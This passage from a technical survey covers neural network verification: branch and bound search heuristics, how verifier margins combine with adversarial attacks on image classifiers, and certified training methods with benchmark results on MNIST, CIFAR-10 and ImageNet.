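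The simulated annealing results also suggest that p̂ plays a limited role. Early in the search, this version takes the lower-scoring child almost half the time, yet its median speedup was 2.18, compared with 2.21 for the greedy version. Zhang and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature by only 0.1% per step on the widest CIFAR-10 network. After 500 steps, this search still takes a child whose score is 0.1 lower about 42% of the time, yet on average it was faster than the greedy version. If p̂ were a reliable guide, ignoring it this often should have made the search slower.

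The annealing version's median speedup of 7.0 on the smallest CIFAR-10 network is hard to explain. Choosing children at random from the top of the tree spreads the work fairly evenly across its branches, much as breadth-first search does, so it should not be many times faster than a queue. The version's weak preference for high scores may be enough to make this difference, or the two programs may differ in some way besides the order in which they examine subproblems.

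Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with balanced Olive on 375 problems, using either depth alone or p̂ alone in the weighted score. One version was 5.33 times as fast as Ivan and the other 7.67 times. They attribute the better result to p̂, but the settings they list contradict their formula. They give the depth term a weight of 1 in the version that supposedly uses only p̂ and 0 in the version that supposedly uses only depth, so it is uncertain which term performed better. Removing either term did not eliminate the speedup over Ivan, but both versions still used the old tree's depths and margins to decide which leaves to add first.

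A cleaner experiment would keep everything else fixed and compare three depth-first searches on violated properties. The first would always take the child with the lower p̂, the second the child with the higher p̂, and the third a random child. If p̂ indicates where the violations are, the first search should be the fastest and the second the slowest.

### When the score favors the wrong half

In the five-neuron example, p̂ points the wrong way after the split on ReLU(x), with −1.5 for the safe left half and −0.55 for the violated right half. The margin before the split, −3.525, serves as p̂_min, and K is 5. With λ = ½, the scores are:

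left: ½ · 1/5 + ½ · 1.5/3.525 = 0.313

right: ½ · 1/5 + ½ · 0.55/3.525 = 0.178.

Greedy Oliva therefore explores the safe half first. Tuning λ can't prevent this, because both halves have the same depth and any weight below 1 favors the one with the lower p̂. At λ = 1 the scores are equal and the choice is random.

The time lost depends on whether the verifier updates the neurons' ranges after each split. If it does, splitting either copy of ReLU(x + ½) also makes the other copy stable. Both parts of the left half then have a margin of 1, and the search moves to the right half after two wasted verifier runs.

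Suppose instead that the verifier saves time by keeping the ranges it computed for the two halves. It still applies the sign constraint from each new split, but it doesn't use that constraint to narrow the range of the other copy. BaBSR would split the positively weighted copy first, which leaves the relaxation error of the negatively weighted copy in place:

| Subproblem split | Neuron | Margins of the two parts | Scores |
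|---|---|---|---|
| Left half, −1 to 0 | ReLU(x + ½), weight 10 | −1.5 and −1.5 | 0.413 and 0.413 |
| −1 to −½ | ReLU(x + ½), weight −10 | 1 and 1 | Both proved |
| −½ to 0 | ReLU(x + ½), weight −10 | 1 and 1 | Both proved |
| Right half, 0 to 1 | ReLU(x − ½), weight 4 | −0.55 and −0.55 | 0.278 and 0.278 |
| ½ to 1 | ReLU(x − ½), weight −4 | 0.45 and −0.1 | One proved, one real counterexample |

The first three rows account for six verifier runs on the safe half. The first split there does not improve the bound, but it raises the score from 0.313 to 0.413 because the depth term counts every split. On a network with thousands of ReLUs this increase would be negligible, but the low p̂ alone would still keep the search on the left.

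Once the left half is closed, the search takes four more runs to find the counterexample at x = 1, or six if the tie between the two parts of the right half is broken the other way. Starting with the right half and staying there would have avoided all six runs on the left.

ABONN's exploration bonus doesn't help here. After four runs on the left half, that branch contains five subproblems, while the right branch still has one. With c = 0.2, the left branch's value including the bonus is 0.589 and the right's is 0.573, so the search stays on the left for the last two runs. A slightly larger c would have made it switch, but in a larger tree the best c would depend on how misleading the scores were.

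Simulated annealing makes the search more likely to examine the violated half. At the first choice between the halves, the temperature is 0.98 and the scores differ by 0.135, so the search takes the violated half with a probability of about 44%. A second run with different random numbers may also choose differently, whereas a deterministic search repeats the same mistakes.

Repeated runs can help even if each one often fails. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a counterexample within the time limit, five independent runs have an 83% chance of finding at least one. Zhang and colleagues ran the annealing version five times on each of their problems. It usually took between half and twice as long as the greedy version, but on two of the CIFAR-10 networks it solved some problems that seemed difficult for the greedy search.

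They also compared it with ABONN on 34 violated properties. On problems that took longer than 300 seconds, ABONN often found no counterexample, while repeated runs of Oliva did. The clearest case was instance 28, where ABONN found no counterexample even when allowed to run past the 1,000-second limit, but repeated annealing runs found one. One would expect this if the score had led ABONN into the wrong part of the tree, although a single instance can't show how common such failures are.

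The comparison also gives Oliva several attempts, so its total running time can be much longer than that of one successful run. If the property holds, restarting is worse than continuing, because each new run must re-prove subproblems that the previous run had already proved.

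## Combining the margin with attacks

A verifier approaches the true margin m* from below, and an attack approaches it from above. Together, p̂ and the attack bound U, the lowest value of f that an attack has found, form a bracket:

p̂ ≤ m* ≤ U.

A problem stays open only while p̂ is zero or less and U is positive.

### What the two bounds add to each other

On the right half of the five-neuron example, the triangle program gives p̂ = −0.55 and proposes x = 0.5 as a counterexample. This counterexample is spurious because f is 0.45 there, but it is still a useful starting point for an attack because f falls steadily to the right. Gradient descent with steps of 0.1 reaches x = 0.9, where f is still positive at 0.01, and then finds a real counterexample at x = 1, where f is −0.1.

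The width of the bracket is the sum of two errors:

U − p̂ = (m* − p̂) + (U − m*).

The slack is m* − p̂, and the attack's shortfall is U − m*. At x = 0.5, the width is 1, made up of 0.45 of slack and 0.55 of shortfall. At x = 1, the shortfall is zero, so the width equals the slack.

Comparing U for one subproblem with p̂ for another helps when the goal is to find the value of m* and not just its sign, though it can't rank two open subproblems. Once an attack has found an input with a margin of −0.1, a subproblem with a p̂ of −0.05 can't contain the worst input, so the search can drop it even though it may contain a violation.

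The bracket can also expose faulty software. If U is below p̂, the verifier has a bug or rounding has affected one of the values. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, makes a similar check by testing whether values from real runs of the network lie inside the computed bounds, according to its team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

A positive U does not by itself prove that the property holds. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if the output range it has found excludes a violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, including a false claim that a property holds.

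### How each bound can fail

On the whole region of the five-neuron example, the triangle program returns x = −0.5, where f is flat. A gradient descent attack that starts there has no slope to follow, so it never moves and U stays at 1. Random restarts solve this problem easily. Half of all starting points lie to the right of zero, so the chance that ten independent starts all miss that half is only about 1 in 1,000.

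An attack can also get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a violation. Suppose the function were f(x) = 1 − 1.1·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x), which falls in both directions from zero. From any negative start, gradient descent moves left and stops at x = −1, where f is 0.5, although the violation is at the other end. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) names two main reasons why attacks miss counterexamples, which are such local minima and masked gradients that point in unhelpful directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a very large number of restarts can't guarantee that an attack will find a counterexample.

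The verifier has neither problem because it covers the whole region at once. Its weakness is slack, which has different causes. An attack may therefore quickly settle a problem on which the verifier's bounds are loose, and the verifier may quickly settle one on which the attack does poorly.

### Attacks before and during the search

Most tools attack first because a gradient attack takes seconds and a full search can take minutes or hours. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) reports that all three verifiers tested (α,β-CROWN, Oval and VeriNet) begin with an attack. NNV tests a fixed number of sampled inputs before it computes any bounds. Agate, a newcomer in the 2026 competition, runs its attack and its branch and bound in parallel.

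The verifier can also supply starting points during the search. VeriNet starts a gradient search from the input that its linear program returns, and splits the problem only if that search fails. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a simpler check that only runs the network on the inputs where the linear bound is lowest. In the five-neuron example, this check would find no violation at x = 0.5 on the right half, and would miss the violation that a few gradient steps reach. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead repeats a gradient attack with many settings.

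### Attacking through activation patterns

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack for problems that existing attacks and verifiers both fail to solve. It searches over the signs of the ReLUs' inputs instead of over the network's inputs. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear, so a linear program can find the exact worst input for those signs without getting stuck in a local minimum.

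According to the BaB-Attack paper, verifiers typically split the subproblem with the lowest bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree that is unsuitable for finding counterexamples. BaB-Attack instead compares subproblems at the same depth. It expands each by several levels at once, computes p̂ for all the resulting subproblems in a large batch, and keeps a limited number for the next round. To choose them, it discards any with a positive p̂ and samples from the rest with probability proportional to exp(−T·p̂), where T is 0.1.

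As printed, this formula gives p̂ little influence. The two halves of the five-neuron example have margins of −1.5 and −0.55, so the safe half is only 1.1 times as likely to be drawn first. If the program instead divides by T, as is usual for a temperature, the safe half is more than 13,000 times as likely. In either case, keeping several subproblems reduces the harm from a misleading p̂.

Three further steps use an exact solver, and two of them rely on a pool of near misses, inputs from earlier attacks where f is positive but small:

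- The solver searches the most promising subproblems before all their signs are fixed.
- "Diving" also fixes the signs that most of the near misses share, for example those on which at least 90% agree. This shrinks the problem but may exclude the counterexample.
- A bottom-up search starts from one near miss, keeps most of its signs, and frees those on which the pool disagrees. Any better input that it finds joins the pool.

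Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran three strong attacks on all 10,000 test images for each of several networks. Two of the attacks used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. On the six networks with many undecided images, the attacks broke 13,430 images, and 3,200 remained neither broken nor verified. With a limit of an hour per image, BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200, and an exact solver given the whole problem broke 56. On one MNIST network, BaB-Attack broke 32 images in an average of 167 seconds each, while the solver broke 20 in an average of 2,210 seconds each.

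About 97% of the hard images therefore stayed undecided. Some may be robust, in which case no attack can succeed. BaB-Attack still narrowed the bracket on images it couldn't break, because it reached lower values of f than the earlier attacks on the four networks for which the paper plots results.

They also tested which parts of the method matter, including a version that chooses subproblems at random. The table gives the number of images broken on two MNIST networks:

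| Version | Network A (20 images) | Network B (616 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of subproblems | 8 | 4 |
| Choice guided by p̂ | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with bottom-up search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

This comparison tests the usefulness of p̂ more directly than the experiments on suspiciousness, because the baseline also goes deep into the tree. On network A, guiding the search with p̂ doubled the number of images broken. On network B, it added only two, which could be chance, while the bottom-up search, guided by near misses from attacks, added 25.

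### Ordering the wrong labels

A robustness problem with ten classes consists of nine smaller ones, each asking whether the network can prefer one particular wrong label. A single violation settles the whole problem. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore check the labels in order of how likely each seems to be violated. They bound every score over the region and define the "affinity" of a wrong label as

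highest possible wrong score − lowest possible correct score.

If a wrong label's affinity is negative, the network can't output that label, so the method discards it. The method sorts the remaining labels from largest affinity to smallest.

Affinity is a verifier margin with the sign reversed, so eager falsification examines the label with the lowest p̂ first. The margin is loose because it is calculated from separate ranges for the two scores. In Guo and colleagues' worked example, the correct score ranges from 1 to 14 and one wrong score from −4 to 8. The affinity is therefore 8 − 1 = 7, and the label stays on the list, even though their formulas for the scores imply that the correct score is always at least 1 higher than this wrong score.

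Guo and colleagues tested whether listing labels by verifier margin, lowest first, predicts which ones have real counterexamples. Using 100 MNIST images, six networks and a range of region sizes, they measured how often the label in each position had one. In most cases this frequency fell steadily down the list, which is direct evidence that lower verifier margins go with more violations. In one case, on a network with five hidden layers, the fourth label had more violations than the first, which they attribute to loose bounds. The test compares labels for the same image, so the result may not carry over to subproblems in a search tree. It also doesn't show whether the pointwise margins, which need no verifier, would order the labels just as well.

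The largest speedup came from using fast bounds to rule out wrong labels, not from falsification. On one convolutional network, the verifier DeepZ took 2,362 seconds for 100 images, while the new method took under 11 seconds, making it about 219 times as fast. All 100 images were robust, and the fast bounds left almost nothing to check, so nearly all of the 11 seconds went into computing the order. Neurify provides a fairer test because it discards impossible labels anyway, and ordering made its verification at most about 5.5 times as fast.

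The gain also shrinks as regions grow. An earlier version of the method, from Wan, Zhang and colleagues' *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), cut an exact verifier's time on a small network by 97% when each pixel could change by 1, but by 0.5% when it could change by 11. More labels have violations on a larger region, so the order of checking them matters less. Checking labels separately also repeats work that a joint check would do once. On one network, this made Neurify 11% to 22% slower for all but the smallest regions.

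The ACT team lists eager falsification among the sources of its search design, along with three newer methods: ABONN's tree search, Oliva's randomized search and BMiner's depth prediction. ACT came tenth of 13 in 2026, but it entered only 14 of the 30 sets of problems, so its rank is a poor measure of how well the combination works. According to Zhang's slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, BaB-Attack became part of α,β-CROWN in 2022. The α,β-CROWN team's 2026 description lists bounding and splitting methods but doesn't mention BaB-Attack.

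### Predicting whether a run will finish

When neither bound crosses zero, a tool can spend its whole time limit on a problem without reaching an answer. Kaulen, König and Hoos predict such timeouts from the run's progress. Every 10 seconds, a classifier made of 200 decision trees estimates whether the verifier will finish within 600 seconds. If the classifier is at least 99% confident of a timeout, the method stops the run and reports "unknown", so a wrong prediction can lose a result but can't produce a false proof.

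The classifier uses the pointwise margin, the initial bounds, the lowest margin the attack found and the number of unstable ReLUs. It also uses values that change during the run, such as the current bounds for the whole problem, the number of subproblems, the depth of the tree and the share of branches proved. Each checkpoint has its own classifier, because a p̂ of −1 after 10 seconds is more promising than the same value after 500 seconds.

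Across three verifiers and up to 11 sets of problems, the method caught 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable problems that were still running at the first checkpoint. It saved 64% of the running time on average. For α,β-CROWN, total GPU time fell from about 326 to 71 hours, and the number of problems solved fell from 5,785 to 5,768. Ten of the 17 lost problems came from one set with very few timeouts to learn from. Lowering the required confidence to 50% cut the total to 35 hours but lost 160 problems.

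These savings come from a simulation on recorded runs, and they leave out the computing time needed to produce training data. Each combination of verifier and problem set had its own classifier, trained on several hundred runs that had continued until they finished or timed out. The method is therefore worthwhile when someone has many more problems of the same kind to verify.

Kaulen and colleagues also measured which information the predictions depend on. For α,β-CROWN, the most important inputs were the number of subproblems and the current lower bound. The initial bounds and the attack's margin mattered mainly at early checkpoints. However, on two small networks where α,β-CROWN also used an exact solver, removing the attack's margin increased the running time and reduced the number of problems solved. The pointwise margin mattered little for α,β-CROWN but more for VeriNet, probably because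 VeriNet's attack is weaker and gives a less useful U.

Predicting the exact running time was much harder. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between actual times and those predicted from information available after 10 seconds was 0.95 on one set of problems but −0.37 on another, and Kaulen and colleagues judged the predictions too unreliable to use. Their classifier also doesn't predict whether the property holds, because a run that finishes early counts as solved whether p̂ became positive or an attack succeeded.

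## Using the margin as a training objective

Certified training keeps the property fixed and adjusts the network's weights. For each training example, it computes the verifier margin p̂, includes it in a loss, and uses the gradient to update the weights to lower that loss. This can produce a network with less slack before any splitting, whereas branch and bound can only reduce the slack on a fixed network by splitting the problem into subproblems.

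### The worst-case loss

The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, depends on how far the correct score exceeds each wrong one. Certified training replaces each of these differences with a lower bound that holds on the whole region. If p̂ᵢ is the verifier margin against wrong label i, the loss is

L = ln(1 + exp(−p̂₁) + exp(−p̂₂) + …).

With interval bounds, p̂ᵢ is the lowest possible correct score minus the highest possible score for label i. Since no p̂ᵢ exceeds the true margin, L is at least as large as the ordinary loss at the worst input in the region. The cat picture has pointwise margins of 2.1 against "dog" and 4.8 against "ship", so its ordinary loss is 0.12. If the verifier margins are 0.3 and 1.5, L is 0.67. When L is below ln 2, about 0.69, every p̂ᵢ must be positive, which proves that the label can't change within the region.

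The five-neuron example shows what the gradient does. Suppose f is the difference between two class scores and training keeps the weights of each pair of copies equal and opposite. Let a, w and v be the sizes of the weights on ReLU(x), ReLU(x + ½) and ReLU(x − ½), which start at 1.1, 10 and 4. The interval margin is

p̂ = 1 − a − 1.5w − 0.5v = −17.1.

At such a low margin, L is almost exactly −p̂. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore lowers a by 0.1, w by 0.15 and v by 0.05, which raises p̂ by 0.35. The true margin, 1 − a, rises by only 0.1. The other 0.25 comes from reducing slack, because w and v don't affect the network's output. If w and v shrink to zero, the interval margin becomes exact. A search over subproblems can't change w or v, so it has to remove the same slack by splitting.

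Training on the full region from the start is unstable in practice. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), Gowal and colleagues raised ε slowly from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss.

### What tight interval bounds cost

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured how much training tightens the bounds. Their measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the interval range, so it is 1 when the intervals are exact. For ReLU networks, they compute it on regions so small that no neuron changes sign.

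In newly initialized linear networks, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Interval training raised the tightness of ReLU networks almost to 1, while methods that don't use intervals barely changed it.

Tightness restricts the network, though. For two linear layers, intervals are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. If no weight is zero, one can then freely choose at most 19 of the 100 signs in the input–output matrix of a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs. Mao and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for the lower accuracy of interval-trained networks. They also found that high tightness isn't generally necessary for robustness, so interval training may restrict a network more than robustness requires.

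### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with tighter relaxations gave worse results, although one would expect a tighter relaxation to restrict the network less and so do better. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The last two columns give certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the region.

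| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The tightness score is the area under a curve showing the share of images certified at each radius, for a normally trained MNIST network. hBox uses interval bounds for unstable ReLUs and exact expressions elsewhere. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden ranges with intervals and the output bound with CROWN.

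The cause must be the optimization, at least for hBox, which is provably tighter than intervals on every network. So hBox would certify at least 86.8% of images on the MNIST network that interval training produced. Training with hBox could have reached the same weights, but gradient descent didn't find them.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failures to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity, which arises because CROWN's lower line switches between slopes 0 and 1. This switch is also why CROWN's margin can fall after a split. For the function ReLU(x + b) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, CROWN's lower bound is 1 when b is at most 0, and b when b is between 0 and 1. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as b rises past 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. When b is below 0, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot detect the drop in advance.

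The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. An interval bound is piecewise linear as those weights move in one direction. CROWN and DeepZ use the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and later layers combine many such fractions. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the resulting bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. That degree is a worst-case limit, but such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

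A controlled experiment supports the role of continuity. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval bounds by widening every ReLU's input range on both sides. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 85.4% with a widening of 0.01, 73.4% with 2, and 13.4% with 5, so tighter bounds do help when nothing else changes. They then varied the widening between 0 and 2, which made the bounds tighter than a constant widening of 2 but added discontinuities. Certified accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.3% when there were few discontinuities, but fell to 24.9% when there were many.

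The two properties don't explain the whole ranking. CROWN-IBP has both flaws but did better than DeepZ, which has only one. Jovanović and colleagues say it is hard to quantify how much each property matters, because this may depend on the dataset and network. They also tried to repair the relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions outperformed intervals.

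### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, a different optimizer might make tight bounds useful. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They prove that this average is continuous even where the original loss jumps. On one small network, changes with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

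Their first method estimates the gradient from loss values alone by comparing pairs of opposite random changes. The table shows certified accuracy on a small three-layer network. They used the same complete verifier for all the networks, so the training bound doesn't affect how strictly each one is judged.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
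| Intervals, ordinary | 91.2% | 77.2% | 37.7% | 25.7% |
| DeepPoly, ordinary | 90.0% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 23.0% |
| Intervals, smoothed | 87.0% | 74.0% | 34.1% | 21.8% |
| DeepPoly, smoothed | 91.5% | 74.3% | 39.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beats intervals in every column, as expected if the optimizer had been limiting it. But smoothing also made interval training worse, probably because 256 samples give only a rough gradient for a network with many weights. Interval training without smoothing is still the best of the four at the two larger radii.

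The method doesn't need the bound to be differentiable, so Balauca and colleagues could also train a tiny MNIST network with α-CROWN. The network reached 85.2%, compared with 85.0% with smoothed DeepPoly, 82.5% with ordinary interval training and 68.5% with ordinary DeepPoly training.

A second method averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed weight settings and is up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%. Intervals reached only 45.4% on the same network, so the tighter bound did much better even without smoothing, and the puzzle of looser bounds training better doesn't arise on every network. Training with DeepPoly is still too slow for the seven-layer network that most recent papers use.

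A bound that certifies well can therefore still work poorly as a training objective. On a normally trained network, interval bounds certify very little and CROWN certifies far more. But training on CROWN's gradient often leads to worse weights, while training on interval bounds can produce a network on which they certify a lot. Smoothing shows that how well a bound works for training also depends on the optimizer.

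### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on attacked images lowers the loss at the attack bound U, which underestimates the worst-case loss. Interval training lowers an overestimate. Most of the strongest recent methods for ReLU networks combine the two. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* introduces three simple combinations, each with a weight α between 0 and 1:

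- MTL-IBP mixes the losses: (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (worst-case interval loss).
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the same two losses.
- CC-IBP mixes the margins, (1 − α)U + αp̂ for each wrong label, and then computes the loss.

SABR, an earlier method, computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial input instead of on the whole region. The box has radius λε, and SABR moves it inward if part of it would lie outside the region.

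In the original five-neuron example, an attack finds x = 1, where f is −0.1, while the interval margin is −17.1. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP trains on a margin of −0.27. With λ = 0.1, SABR uses the box from 0.8 to 1, where every ReLU is stable, and gets an interval margin of −2.9. Both are much closer to the true margin of −0.1, but neither is a valid lower bound in general. A low training loss therefore no longer proves that the property holds, and a complete verifier has to check the trained network.

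*Expressive Losses* reports that choosing α or λ to make the mixed loss closer to the true worst-case loss doesn't necessarily lead to a better combination of accuracy and robustness. It argues that the important property is being able to move continuously between the two extremes and tune the setting for each problem.

The best setting can be close to pure attack training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) lowered the weight on the interval loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the bounds tight.

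### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network trained only on attacked images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains a new network, the student, so that its internal features resemble the teacher's. This method, CC-Dist, uses the CC-IBP loss to keep the student verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher resisted attacks on 73.3% of test images and the student on 70.7%. The verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

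AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student's class probabilities on an attacked image to match the teacher's on the original. This gives the margin a finite target, whereas ordinary attack training always rewards a larger margin. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the target margin is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

### The best results in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues retuned four older methods: intervals, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each, they searched for a range of settings, some favoring standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and others favoring certified accuracy. The table combines their results with those of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues. It covers ReLU networks and changes of up to ε to each pixel value.

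| Dataset | ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Intervals, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SABR, retuned | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
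| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Mixed losses help most at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, retuned MTL-IBP reached 64.5% certified accuracy and retuned interval training reached 56.0%. At 8/255 they reached 35.3% and 35.4%, so certified accuracy for ReLU networks has barely improved on plain interval training at that radius. SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron that limits how fast the output can change, does better at 8/255, with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy.

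Some of the progress reported in earlier papers came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned baselines. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably when older ones are tuned as carefully. Kaulen and colleagues found the same for CROWN-IBP, which reached 76.3% standard and 60.9% certified accuracy at 2/255, up from 67.6% and 57.1% in *CTBENCH*. They credit part of the improvement to restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss, which later work had dropped.

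Small differences in the table mean little. De Palma's 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist at 8/255 is ±0.5 percentage points. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own setup with a different teacher, it certified 59.8% at 2/255, compared with De Palma's average of 64.4%. That gap is larger than the differences between most of the leading methods.

Kaulen and colleagues also followed the common practice of choosing settings based on results on the test images, which inflates the scores. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every method did worse at 2/255. Some of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on.
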